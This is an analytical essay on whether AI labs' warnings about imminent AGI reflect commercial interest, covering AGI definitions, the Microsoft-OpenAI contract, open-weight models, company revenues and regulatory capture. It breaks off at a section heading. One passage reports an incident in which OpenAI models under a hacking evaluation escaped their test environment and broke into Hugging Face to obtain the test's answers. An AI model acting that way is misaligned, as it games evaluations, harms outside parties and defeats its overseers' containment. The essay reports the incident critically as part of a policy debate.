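# Do Warnings About Imminent AGI Reflect Commercial Interest? Company Claims, Open Models and the Evidence on Capability

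## What is being argued about, and how each company earns its money

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of mental work. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all trying to build it. Their leaders also warn that it could arrive within a few years and could do enormous harm, including causing human extinction. All three sell access to frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time: OpenAI through ChatGPT, Anthropic through Claude, and Google through Gemini. So the people urging governments to worry about the technology often profit from it. Some critics see the warnings as marketing, or as an attempt to get rules that hurt competitors. Defenders answer that the companies believe what they say, and that many researchers with no commercial stake give the same warnings.

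Daily Sabah reported that within a few weeks in June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both announced that they had filed preliminary papers for public share offerings, and both suggested international schemes for slowing the industry down. Both were worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable AI systems, which then do the same. Anthropic called this plausible but uncertain, while OpenAI predicted it by March 2028 and treats it as a goal. Meanwhile, each company was releasing a new model roughly every four to six weeks.

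Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company gives to potential shareholders, followed in October. According to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026), it includes a warning about "catastrophic existential risks to humanity". Existential risks are risks of extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The warning is poor evidence for either side, because American securities law requires companies to disclose material risks to investors, and a careful lawyer would want it included whatever the founders believed.

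### Belief, gain and truth

People arguing about the warnings tend to conflate three questions: whether the speaker believes the warning, whether the speaker gains from it, and whether it is true. Answering one settles less about the others than people on both sides think.

A company that sells a dangerous product can be sincere when it warns about the danger. In his letter to shareholders for 2002, the investor Warren Buffett called derivatives "financial weapons of mass destruction", and over the following years his company collected billions of dollars by selling some. Few people doubt that he meant it. He thought he could price his own contracts safely and others could not, which is close to what AI companies say about themselves.

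A warning can be true even when the company giving it stands to gain. In 1986 DuPont, the largest maker of the refrigerant gases known as CFCs, came out in favour of international limits on them. It was developing substitutes that it could sell once the limits came in, but CFCs were also destroying the ozone layer.

A sincere warning can still be wrong. In 2019, OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared the consequences of release. OpenAI now calls that fear "a misplaced worry" in *Our principles*.

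The best-known critics, all quoted in one Daily Sabah article, make different objections. David Sacks, who served as the Trump administration's top AI adviser, accuses Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to get regulation that would sideline its competitors. Gary Marcus, an academic and long-standing critic of AI hype, doubts that the companies mean what they say. He told reporters that the talk of a slowdown "comes off to me as pre-IPO marketing". Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging app Signal, argues that the companies are warning about the wrong thing, and that the danger lies in job losses, surveillance and concentrated power today.

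The word "hype" adds to the confusion. It is most useful for a claim that is stronger than the evidence for it, whoever makes the claim and whatever they earn. In that sense, a warning can serve the speaker's interests without being hype, and a professor with no investments can still engage in hype. Financial accounts and contracts can show who gains from a claim, but not how capable a model is.

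### What counts as AGI

Whether AGI is near depends a good deal on what the term means, and the companies define it differently. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is a high bar in that the system must work on its own and outperform people. But the definition does not specify whether "most" refers to occupations, hours or wages, or whether work such as nursing and plumbing counts. If it does, software without a body may never qualify.

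OpenAI's 2023 agreement with Microsoft, its biggest corporate backer, reportedly defined AGI very differently. In December 2024 the news site The Information described documents in which OpenAI had explained the definition to investors. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes the key passage, under which OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion in total. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes the same report slightly differently, saying the systems also had to outperform humans at most commercially valuable work.

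If profit is the only test, a system that is excellent at placing advertisements could count as AGI without being good at anything else. Under either account, a system that could do any desk job might fail to qualify if free rivals kept its price close to the cost of running it, leaving little profit.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, dislikes the term AGI and used "powerful AI" instead in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He described a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to use a computer in all the ways a remote worker does, and able to carry out by itself tasks that take hours, days or weeks. Its owner could run millions of copies, each working perhaps 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He summarised this as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Revenue is not part of the definition, and physical labour is included only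 through robots or laboratory equipment that the system could control by computer.

Two people could therefore hold identical views about the technology while one predicts "powerful AI" in two years and the other predicts AGI, as the charter defines it, in fifteen. Many public forecasts don't define their terms, which makes them close to worthless.

*The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) goes further, arguing that the definitions mainly serve the economic arrangements of the people who offer them or the mystique of fringe ideologies. It cites the $100 billion test and Mark Zuckerberg's remark that he has no "one-sentence, pithy definition". The argument is plainly right about the contract definition, which lawyers wrote to divide money. It is weaker against Amodei's version. His criteria favor Anthropic's product, but outsiders can check most of them against what a model does, and his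 prediction has a public date by which it could prove wrong.

OpenAI has begun to talk less about a threshold. In the principles it published in April 2026, which Euronews (2026) compared with the charter, the company writes that society must contend with "each successive level of AI capability", which fits gradual progress better than a single endpoint.

### What the Microsoft contract made depend on AGI

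For nearly seven years, the definition of AGI also had financial consequences for OpenAI and Microsoft. Microsoft put $1 billion into OpenAI in 2019, and OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Willison explains that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. OpenAI therefore stood to gain from reaching AGI early, while Microsoft stood to gain from a delay. The 2023 profit test helped Microsoft, because OpenAI could hardly claim to have passed it while losing money.

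The two companies rewrote the terms in October 2025. Any declaration of AGI by OpenAI would now need confirmation from an independent panel of experts. A good deal still hung on the answer, as OpenAI (2025) set out:

- Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's intellectual property would stay exclusive until AGI. So would the position of Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, as the only seller of OpenAI's models through an API (application programming interface, the channel by which other companies' software uses a model).
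- OpenAI would go on paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft would keep access to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first.

Microsoft's basic right to use the models and products already no longer depended on whether AGI had been reached. It ran through 2032 and covered models built after AGI.

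The current terms date from April 27, 2026. Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's technology through 2032, but OpenAI can license the same technology to others and sell its products through any cloud provider. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 at the same percentage, up to a total cap, and OpenAI (2026) describes them as "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison interprets that phrase as ending the AGI clause. The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026) reports that the companies scrapped the clause, and quotes a person familiar with Microsoft's position: "We gave up exclusivity in return for certainty."

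The same person spoke of Microsoft's "fear of them triggering the AGI clause". Microsoft could have had this fear without expecting AGI soon, because a partner that may leave at a point it helps to define is a business risk whether or not AGI ever arrives. That risk alone gave Microsoft reason to bargain for the clause's removal.

Since April, none of OpenAI's published terms with Microsoft has depended on AGI, so its executives' claims that AGI is close no longer affect what Microsoft receives. Any commercial gain from those claims would have to come from investors, customers or governments.

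### Closed, open-weight and open-source models

Much of the dispute is about who gets to possess the models. A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, also called parameters. These are billions of numbers that the developer sets by training the model on enormous amounts of text. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, so customers can use the model only through the developer's service. The developer can charge for each use, refuse some requests, watch for misuse and withdraw the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it and modify it, including by training away its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall downloaded copies. The download is free, but running a large model takes expensive servers, so many users pay a cloud company to run it for them.

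Strictly defined, an open-source model includes more than open weights. In 2024 the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition of open source for ordinary software, ruled that an open-source AI system must come with its weights, its code and enough information about its data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Developers that release open weights usually keep their training data private. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle, publishes the training data and code of its Olmo models. Meta called its Llama models open source for years but published neither their training data nor their full training code.

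People often call a model "open source" when its developer has released only the weights, which lends the model open-source software's reputation for safety. That software earned its reputation because strangers could read the code and find the faults. With weights alone, strangers can test and alter a model, but they cannot trace a behaviour back to the data that produced it. The case for open weights therefore has to rest on other merits, such as price, privacy and independence from the supplier.

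Companies also don't divide neatly into open and closed. Google releases small open-weight models called Gemma, and OpenAI's October 2025 agreement with Microsoft allowed it to release open-weight models that meet certain capability criteria.

### Who earns what

Anthropic and OpenAI both earn their money from closed models, but they have different customers. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* names Claude Code, a tool that writes and edits software, as the biggest contributor to the company's growth. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that by September 2026, more than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months, up from about 950 a year earlier.

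OpenAI depends more on the general public. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports that ChatGPT has about 100 million paying customers, or 8.5% of its weekly users. OpenAI has also started to show advertisements. Its quarterly revenue rose by nearly half between spring and summer, as The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* first reported. Growth then seems to have stalled. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that annualized revenue was no higher at the end of November than two months earlier. OpenAI and Anthropic calculate annualized revenue differently, as Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (2026) explains, so quarterly revenue is a safer basis for comparing them.

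Much of this money is spent on computing. Anthropic has committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure, from suppliers that include Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) calculates that Anthropic's yearly revenue has to reach hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup that. Google and Amazon also own shares in Anthropic, so both profit when it does well, even though Google competes with it.

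Microsoft has similar financial ties to OpenAI. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Microsoft received $10 billion in revenue from OpenAI between July and September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's total. OpenAI took in roughly the same amount from all its own customers in those three months. Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026) puts Microsoft's stake in OpenAI at 24% and says Microsoft did not disclose how much of the $10 billion came from its share of OpenAI's revenue and how much from cloud services.

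The table sets these companies beside the main releasers of open weights. Its dollar figures are for July to September 2026.

| Company | What it offers | Who pays it | What raises its income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Closed models (Claude) | Mostly businesses; revenue $16.96 billion, operating loss $567 million, per Financial Express | Customers who will pay extra for the best closed model |
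| OpenAI | Mostly closed models (ChatGPT, the GPT series) | Subscribers, businesses, advertisers; revenue $10 billion, operating loss $10.9 billion, per PYMNTS | The same, plus a very large audience |
| Google | Closed models (Gemini), small open-weight ones, cloud computing | Advertisers and cloud customers; cloud revenue $30.7 billion, per Infobae | Use of its search engine and its cloud, including by rivals |
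| Nvidia | Chips for training and running models | Cloud firms and AI developers | More computing, whoever does it |
| Microsoft | Cloud computing, office software with AI built in | Businesses and OpenAI; Azure revenue $33.2 billion, per Infobae | Use of Azure, and OpenAI's success |
| Amazon | Cloud computing, its own AI chips | Businesses and AI developers, Anthropic among them | Use of its cloud, by closed or open models |
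| Moonshot AI (China) | Open-weight models (Kimi) | Users of its own app and API | Wide adoption that leads to paid use |
| DeepSeek (China) | Open-weight models | Users of its cheap API; its parent, a hedge fund, financed its start | Low running costs and wide adoption |
| Alibaba (China) | Mainly open-weight models (Qwen), cloud computing | Shoppers, merchants and cloud customers | Developers who try Qwen and then rent its servers |
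| Mistral (France) | Open-weight models and some closed ones | Businesses and governments that want control of their own systems | Demand for a European supplier |
| Meta | Open-weight models (the Llama series) | Advertisers on Facebook and Instagram | Cheap AI, from any source, that improves its apps |

Nearly everyone in the argument has a commercial interest in it. Anthropic and OpenAI would gain, and Alibaba would lose, if buyers and lawmakers came to distrust open weights. Nvidia and the cloud firms earn money from computing whichever model runs on it, so open weights threaten them little, but a slowdown would hurt them a lot. Their fortunes closely follow those of the AI companies. Business Today reports that shares in Nvidia and other AI-related companies fell in the autumn of 2026, when OpenAI's sales pace turned out to be $50 billion a year rather than the $70 billion investors had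 calculated. A reader who discounts Amodei's alarm because he sells Claude should discount a chip maker's reassurance just as much.

Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' returns against a stated purpose. Anthropic's purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. A trust whose members have no financial stake can elect a majority of the board. This structure weakens the link between profit and policy, but Anthropic still needs revenue to meet its $895.4 billion of commitments.

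### The main public warnings, 2019 to 2026

- February 2019: OpenAI held back the full GPT-2 and asked other researchers to discuss when to publish such models.
- March 2023: The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, asked all AI developers to pause training of anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.
- May 2023: Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the US Senate for an agency to license the most capable models.
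- May 2023: OpenAI's leaders asked for an international authority like the United Nations' nuclear watchdog.
- May 2023: Hundreds of researchers and executives, Altman and Amodei among them, asked the world to give extinction risk from AI the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war.
- October 2024: Anthropic asked governments to pass narrowly targeted rules within eighteen months.
- May 2025: Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years, and asked companies and officials to be candid about it.
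- October 2025: The Future of Life Institute and prominent scientists asked for a ban on superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe and strong public support.
- January 2026: Amodei, in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, asked for transparency laws and tight controls on chip exports.
- June 2026: Anthropic asked for a worldwide system to suspend frontier development, provided that no competitor used the pause to get ahead.
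- June 2026: OpenAI asked for a multilateral body that could slow frontier development if necessary.
- September 2026: Altman cited safety concerns in calling it "an ill-advised moment to go public", and asked nothing of anyone else.
- October 2026: Anthropic warned of existential risk in its prospectus, which it amended in November, and asked investors to buy its shares.

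## The case that the warnings serve the companies that make them

Critics give three reasons why AI companies might benefit from warning that their own products could kill everyone, though such warnings seem bad for business. A dangerous product sounds like a powerful one, which attracts investors. Frightened governments may pass rules that only big companies can afford to follow. And people who worry about extinction may pay less attention to the harm AI does now.

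The people who hold these views often disagree about policy. David Sacks wants less regulation of AI, while Gary Marcus wants more. Each view also needs its own evidence, because proof that warnings attract investors would not show that the warnings produce favourable laws.

### Danger as advertising

The advertising argument starts from the companies' finances. Investors value OpenAI and Anthropic mostly for what they might earn in future, so both companies need people to believe that the technology will become extraordinarily powerful. Warning that it is dangerous also conveys that it will be powerful, and sounds more candid than boasting, which invites suspicion.

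John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, made this argument about an incident in July 2026. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, with a test called ExploitGym. The models escaped from their closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get the test's answers. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, but the disclosure attracted little notice. Five days later OpenAI announced an "unprecedented cyber incident", which made headlines around the world. In *‘Primarily a PR story’*, published by Hindustan Times, Thickstun says OpenAI's explicit message is that its technology is dangerous, and its implicit message is that the technology is "powerful and worthy of large investments". He traces this messaging campaign to GPT-2, which OpenAI held back in 2019.

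Thickstun accepts that models are getting good at finding security flaws but objects to how OpenAI told the story. Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, called the announcement "a masterclass in branding and marketing", according to The National's *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (2026). She thought it played down what OpenAI had done, and said she would have expected someone to go to prison. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute compared the case to a chemical company whose product had eaten through its container and spilled into the neighbourhood, which would not lead anyone to admire the chemical. If these critics are right, the framing helped OpenAI by impressing investors and drawing attention away from its failure to contain the models.

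Manoj Menon, who runs the advisory firm Twimbit, doubts that OpenAI contrived the episode for publicity. In Hindustan Times' *When the genie escaped the AI cage*, he points out that such a story invites police inquiries, upsets a partner and gives rivals free advertising. This is a good argument against the view that OpenAI wanted the incident, but a weaker reply to Thickstun, because Hugging Face had already made the break-in public and OpenAI could still choose how to describe its own part.

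Warnings about AI could work as advertising even if the people giving them are sincere. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a public post saying that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added that this was not a marketing stunt. Michael Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, replies in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that a warning can be both alarm and advertisement, "intentional or not". He reasons that companies seeking trillion-dollar valuations have to be selling something enormous, and that few things sound bigger than a technology that could end civilisation. Coxon's post may therefore have helped Anthropic sell its shares, even though he gave up his job over the danger.

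Investors might also buy shares in AI companies as insurance. Someone who expects AI to make their work worthless has a reason to own part of the company that builds it. This reasoning applies to mass unemployment but not to extinction, because no investor would survive to benefit.

The warnings are harder to explain as a way to win customers. Smith (2026), in *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen*, imagines a salesman whose microwave oven will paralyse the buyer's family and has a 2 to 25% chance of wiping out humanity, percentages that Altman and Amodei have given for AI. On PBS, the computer scientist Cal Newport called such warnings "doom trolling" and named Anthropic as a leading practitioner. Both find them a bizarre way to sell anything. The advertising argument therefore fits Anthropic, with its business customers, better than OpenAI, with its mass audience.

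The Straits Times' *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing* suggests that the pitch might work anyway because speakers can be more persuasive when they admit the weaknesses of their case. Studies going back to the 1940s have found this effect, especially among educated or sceptical listeners. But the technique works best when speakers go on to answer the objections they raise, and no AI company can yet answer the one about extinction.

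Marcus, who suspects the warnings are marketing, also thinks AI is dangerous. *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths* (Moriarty, 2026) reports that he expects AI to cost lives and considers the companies' self-regulation inadequate. But he disputes that AGI is near. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) quotes him telling a Senate hearing in 2023 that it was not close, "despite all of the media hype". These views are compatible, because unreliable AI could kill people even if its makers exaggerate how powerful it is.

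If companies use warnings as advertisements, they should emphasize dangers that imply ability, such as hacking and self-improvement, and say less about dangers that imply incompetence, such as invented facts and bad medical advice. The best-known warnings fit that pattern, but so would honest warnings from people who expect the technology to keep improving. Warnings used as advertisements should also cluster around product launches and fundraising, but timing is a poor test at present because the companies release models so often that almost any warning falls close to a launch.

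### Fear as a route to favourable rules

In September 2026, after several heads of AI companies had endorsed limits on their own industry, President Trump asked when business leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. Aditya Sinha, writing in The New Indian Express, replies that the economist George Stigler dealt with this question in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation for themselves and that it operates mainly for their benefit. Economists call the result regulatory capture.

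Stigler argued that companies lobby for favourable rules because such a rule may be worth millions to each company in an industry, while voters don't organise against it because it costs each of them only a few dollars. Often the most valuable favour is a barrier to new competitors. Stigler pointed out that the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not let a single new major airline start up since Congress created the board in 1938.

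A rule that costs a company money can still help it if the rule hurts competitors more. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. Suppose, hypothetically, that a law required every developer of a capable model to spend $20 million a year on audits. At its rate of revenue for July to September 2026, Anthropic would take in that much in under three hours. A start-up with yearly revenue of $40 million would have to spend half of it on audits, and some start-ups would give up. Anthropic could then gain more than it spent on audits, because its customers would have fewer alternatives.

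Such rules still need public support, and in 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle explained where it comes from, using the example of laws in parts of the United States that banned alcohol sales on Sundays. Baptists supported the bans on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because the bans removed legal competition for a day. Politicians could satisfy both groups while citing only the Baptists. Yandle argued that the Baptists were sincere and that their sincerity made the arrangement respectable.

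The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied Yandle's comparison to AI in 2023, casting worried researchers as the Baptists and chief executives as the bootleggers. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because Yandle's two groups were separate and Amodei could belong to both. He may sincerely fear the technology and also run a company that would profit from restrictions on it. Andreessen himself invests in AI start-ups, which would bear much of the burden of those restrictions.

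Sacks makes the accusation most aggressively, attributing calls for a slowdown to a "Doomer Industrial Complex", according to the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*. In October 2023, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, accused Altman, Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis of attempting regulatory capture. He was then chief AI scientist at Meta, which was giving its models away. Both men have a stake in the dispute, but their charge can be checked against the rules the companies propose.

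Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the data firm PitchBook, told the Associated Press that the leading companies are presenting themselves as the safest bet for investors and for suppliers such as Nvidia and Google. Money and computing power then flow to them instead of to smaller competitors. Rolfes calls this "a wall or a moat" and expects all the leading companies to profit. If he is right, warnings could protect them even if Congress passes no law.

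Cheap Chinese models give the companies a motive to issue these warnings. Hindustan Times reported in July 2026 that Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $25 per million output tokens (word fragments), against $4.40 for GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model. The same article argues that companies like OpenAI and Google mostly ask for regulation on terms they can easily meet.

OpenAI may also have tried to give the government a financial interest in its success. According to *The Doomsday Moat*, published by Notes from the Circus, OpenAI executives have reportedly discussed giving the US government 5% of the company, worth about $42.6 billion. A government with that stake would lose money if it restricted OpenAI or if a competitor overtook the company. The article adds that Anthropic has held no comparable talks.

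If the regulation argument is right, companies should back requirements they already meet and resist those that would burden them most. Some of the evidence fits. Conrad Stosz, who used to lead the US government's AI testing centre, told the Associated Press that the companies aren't asking the centre for more oversight. They propose to set their own auditing terms and pick their own evaluators. Thezvi's *AI #191* reports that Anthropic had also been circulating a draft bill in Congress that was weaker than a rival proposal, the FRONTIER Act. But a weaker bill would also burden competitors less, so this looks more like an ordinary wish for light regulation than a plan to shut anyone out.

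Other facts fit this case poorly. Anthropic says it has been asking for regulation for several years, which would mean it began well before it filed to go public. The Pentagon blacklisted the company in March 2026, and Sinha observes that companies do not usually capture a regulator that is punishing them. In August the heads of Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI called Trump and stopped a proposed self-regulatory body, arguing that it would entrench the three leading labs. These facts don't rule out attempted capture, since companies can try and fail. But they suggest that the companies opposed to new rules have had more influence in this administration than those asking for them.

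### Extinction talk and present harms

According to the displacement argument, talk of human extinction draws lawmakers' limited time away from harms that are already happening, which look small by comparison. On this view, the companies benefit because rules about those harms would cost them money now.

Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that the autumn's warnings had shifted attention from present dangers back to existential risk. Her main example was military AI, which she said armed forces already use to kill people. Data centres, surveillance and hacking are also awkward subjects for the companies. Meredith Whittaker's list of present dangers overlaps with Shoker's.

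The AI Now Institute, which studies the industry's power, calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments". It gives the example of Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who dismissed the climate effects of data centres by saying that people weren't going to coordinate to solve climate change anyway. On this reasoning, AI's energy use is justified because AI has the best chance of solving the problem. The institute also worries that if AGI is seen as about to transform everything, engineers will be treated as the experts on medicine and education, and the experience of nurses and parents will seem irrelevant. Nurses have had to fight for a say over AI in hospitals, as have parents over facial recognition in schools.

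Companies' descriptions of extinction risk can also hide who is responsible for it. The Independent's *The real reason companies are warning* objected that the extinction statement of May 2023 made the risks sound natural and inevitable, when the companies that signed it were choosing to create them. Newport's *Dear AI Companies* likewise asks the labs to stop posing as reluctant stewards of something that was coming anyway.

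*AGI Hype* presents the displacement argument as a table of incentives. Policy can focus either on today's narrower AI or on AGI, and AGI can either arrive or not. If it arrives, the effect on the industry is unpredictable. If it doesn't, policy focused on today's AI puts real constraints on the companies, while policy focused on AGI lets them profit from ordinary products under few rules. A company should therefore prefer AGI-focused policy whatever it expects to happen. The argument holds only if governments can't do both. It also ignores the possibility that rules written for AGI would apply to today's models, as many of the proposed rules would.

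In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, Jones (2026) uses "criti-hype" to describe companies advertising their power through exaggerated self-criticism, and argues that this can mask everyday harms such as copyright theft. The historian Lee Vinsel coined the word in 2021 to mock academic critics, who he thought were spreading companies' exaggerations by treating them as threats. By Vinsel's standard, a good deal of independent writing about AI risk would also count as criti-hype.

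There is some evidence that warnings about catastrophe don't displace concern about immediate harms. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that after Coxon's resignation, Senator Bernie Sanders called his colleagues to a briefing on AI's "extraordinary dangers". Sanders had already proposed a moratorium on data centres, so he, at least, is concerned about both. In three survey experiments with more than 10,000 participants, published in 2025, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that people who read about existential risk became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Displacement could still occur among lawmakers, however, because Congress has limited time to act on its concerns.

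The displacement argument is also in tension with the regulation argument, since companies that want regulation would not also be trying to avoid it. Both can be true only if the companies want strict rules for building frontier models and loose ones for copyright, energy and surveillance. Those preferences are consistent, but a critic who uses both arguments should state explicitly that the companies hold them.

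### How promises about the future move money now

Sociologists who study expectations look at the effects a promise has before anyone can tell whether it will come true. When a developer promises a technology, investors and governments plan around the promise, competitors fear being left behind, and soon factories and careers depend on it. By then, abandoning the technology looks like losing to competitors. These effects don't depend on whether the promise was accurate or the person who made it was honest.

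"Hype" has a particular meaning in this field. Tech Policy Press's *As the AI bubble deflates* distinguishes the amount of coverage a technology gets from the practice of generating interest to promote it. Researchers can study the promotion without deciding whether its claims are true.

Belsunces Gonçalves calls AGI a case of "deep hype". Ordinary hype fades when the product it is attached to disappoints, but deep hype promises a transformation of civilisation at some vague point in the future, so it never clearly fails. He lists nine kinds of uncertainty that keep it going. Four concern AGI itself: what it is, what it would be used for, when it will arrive and how it would make money. The other five concern its effects on government, the economy, relations between countries, human survival and ethics. When a broad technology disappoints, its promoters can change what they are promising,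 whereas a narrow technology such as insulin either works or doesn't.

This adds two points to the critics' case. The first is that fear can have the same effect as hope, since both make AGI seem inevitable and urgent. The second is that waiting to see who was right may not be enough, because the data centres will still be there even if the forecast is wrong. In April 2025 OpenAI raised up to $40 billion for the stated purpose of AGI research, while researchers disagreed about what AGI was.

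The paper is less convincing about AGI in particular. It interprets selected statements by prominent people but doesn't measure whether any of them affected where money went. It treats AGI as infeasible in some places and as disputed in others. It also says that the Future of Life Institute called for a pause six days after Altman's Senate testimony in May 2023, but the call came almost two months before the testimony. Some of its examples are easier to check than its theory allows. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, said in 2011 that there was a 50% chance of AGI by 2028, so anyone will soon be able to check whether it arrived by then.

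Other critics think the focus on hype is a mistake. *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us* argues that AI is a set of political projects, and that almost none of the problems those projects cause would go away if everyone described the technology accurately. For example, a surveillance system that works as advertised still subjects people to surveillance.

### Sincere, and still the wrong people to write the rules

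Dave Karpf, who studies political communication, sets aside the question of sincerity by granting that Amodei means what he says. He criticizes *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay Amodei published in September 2026. Pacing means deliberately slowing gains in capability so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. Amodei proposes putting outside evaluators inside every leading lab, coordinating limits among companies in democratic countries, and seeking agreements with China.

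In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) says he believes Amodei's concern is sincere, but thinks it comes second to Anthropic's ambitions, since Amodei isn't worried enough to delay taking the company public. Karpf also thinks that every proposal in Amodei's essay would benefit Anthropic, and that the company could drop any that became inconvenient.

Karpf's best argument is about the evaluators' pay. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf answers that bank supervisors are effective because the law puts them there and banks risk large fines. An evaluator at Anthropic would work beside people with the same skills, in a company that advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000. If Anthropic's backers match that salary, the evaluator depends on them, and if nobody does, the evaluator will eventually apply for a job at Anthropic.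 Karpf expects something like the relationship between Enron and Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before Enron collapsed in 2001. Sinha makes a similar point and adds that the company under evaluation would keep a narrow power to redact the findings.

This argument doesn't depend on whether AI is dangerous. If anything, it matters more if AI is very dangerous, because a weak check would then do more damage. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns and advised Coxon before he resigned, fears that AI could lead to catastrophe. He also told the Associated Press that the companies' talk is a way to "dissipate and redirect" the political will to prevent it.

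Karpf's argument is weaker when he treats the share sale as proof of priorities. Amodei could reply that Anthropic needs capital to stay at the frontier, and that less careful companies would lead if it fell behind. That reply is convenient for Anthropic and hard to disprove, which is another reason to want evaluators the company doesn't choose or pay.

### Why a motive does not refute a warning

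All of these arguments concern why companies issue warnings or what effects the warnings have, but a company can gain from a warning that is true, as DuPont did with CFCs. When a commenter raised this objection to *AGI Hype*, its author replied that nobody should base a belief in imminent AGI solely on what the industry says. An interested party's warning still deserves some weight, and simple arithmetic can show how much.

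Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a listener initially sees a 10% chance that AI poses a grave danger. A company has a 90% chance of warning if the danger is real, and a 60% chance if it isn't, because warnings are good for business. In 1,000 such situations, the danger would be real in 100, and the company would warn in 90 of those. It would also warn in 540 of the other 900. Of the 630 warnings, 90 would be correct, so a listener who hears one should raise their estimate from 10% to about 14%.

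An independent expert is more cautious about raising the alarm and would warn with probability 0.6 if the danger is real and 0.15 if it isn't. That gives 60 correct warnings and 135 false alarms, so a listener who hears the expert's warning should put the probability of real danger at about 31%. The expert misses more real dangers than the company, but the expert's warning is stronger evidence because it is less often a false alarm. The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the two probabilities, known as the likelihood ratio, which is 1.5 for the company and 4 for the expert.

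The company's interest makes its warning weaker evidence of danger, but not evidence of safety. If the company were equally likely to warn whether or not the danger was real, the ratio would be 1 and the listener should stay at 10%. A warning would be a reason to feel safer only if the company were more likely to warn when there was no danger, and the critics' arguments don't show that.

Silence is informative too. With the same numbers, a company's silence would lower the listener's estimate to just under 3%, while an expert's would lower it only to about 5%, because the company has more reason to warn.

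The dispute about motives is about the 0.6. Critics argue that this figure is high, and evidence that a warning had hurt a company would lower it. Repeated warnings are weaker evidence than they seem. If OpenAI warns for the same commercial reasons as Anthropic, a second warning adds little to the first. Surveys of independent researchers can add more, but only to the extent that the researchers reached their own conclusions. An expert who is alarmed mainly by what Anthropic has published about Claude is partly repeating Anthropic, so the listener's estimate should stay well below 31%.

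## The case that the warnings are sincere and would be made anyway

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, thinks the commercial explanations are easy to refute. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) argues that experts outside the companies are just as concerned as those inside, that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that a plot of this kind would be "incredibly dumb". Alexander has ties to the people he defends. He wrote *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario about rapid AI progress, with Daniel Kokotajlo, whose resignation from OpenAI he cites as evidence. But nearly all of his evidence is public, and some of it is very good.

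### Researchers outside the companies

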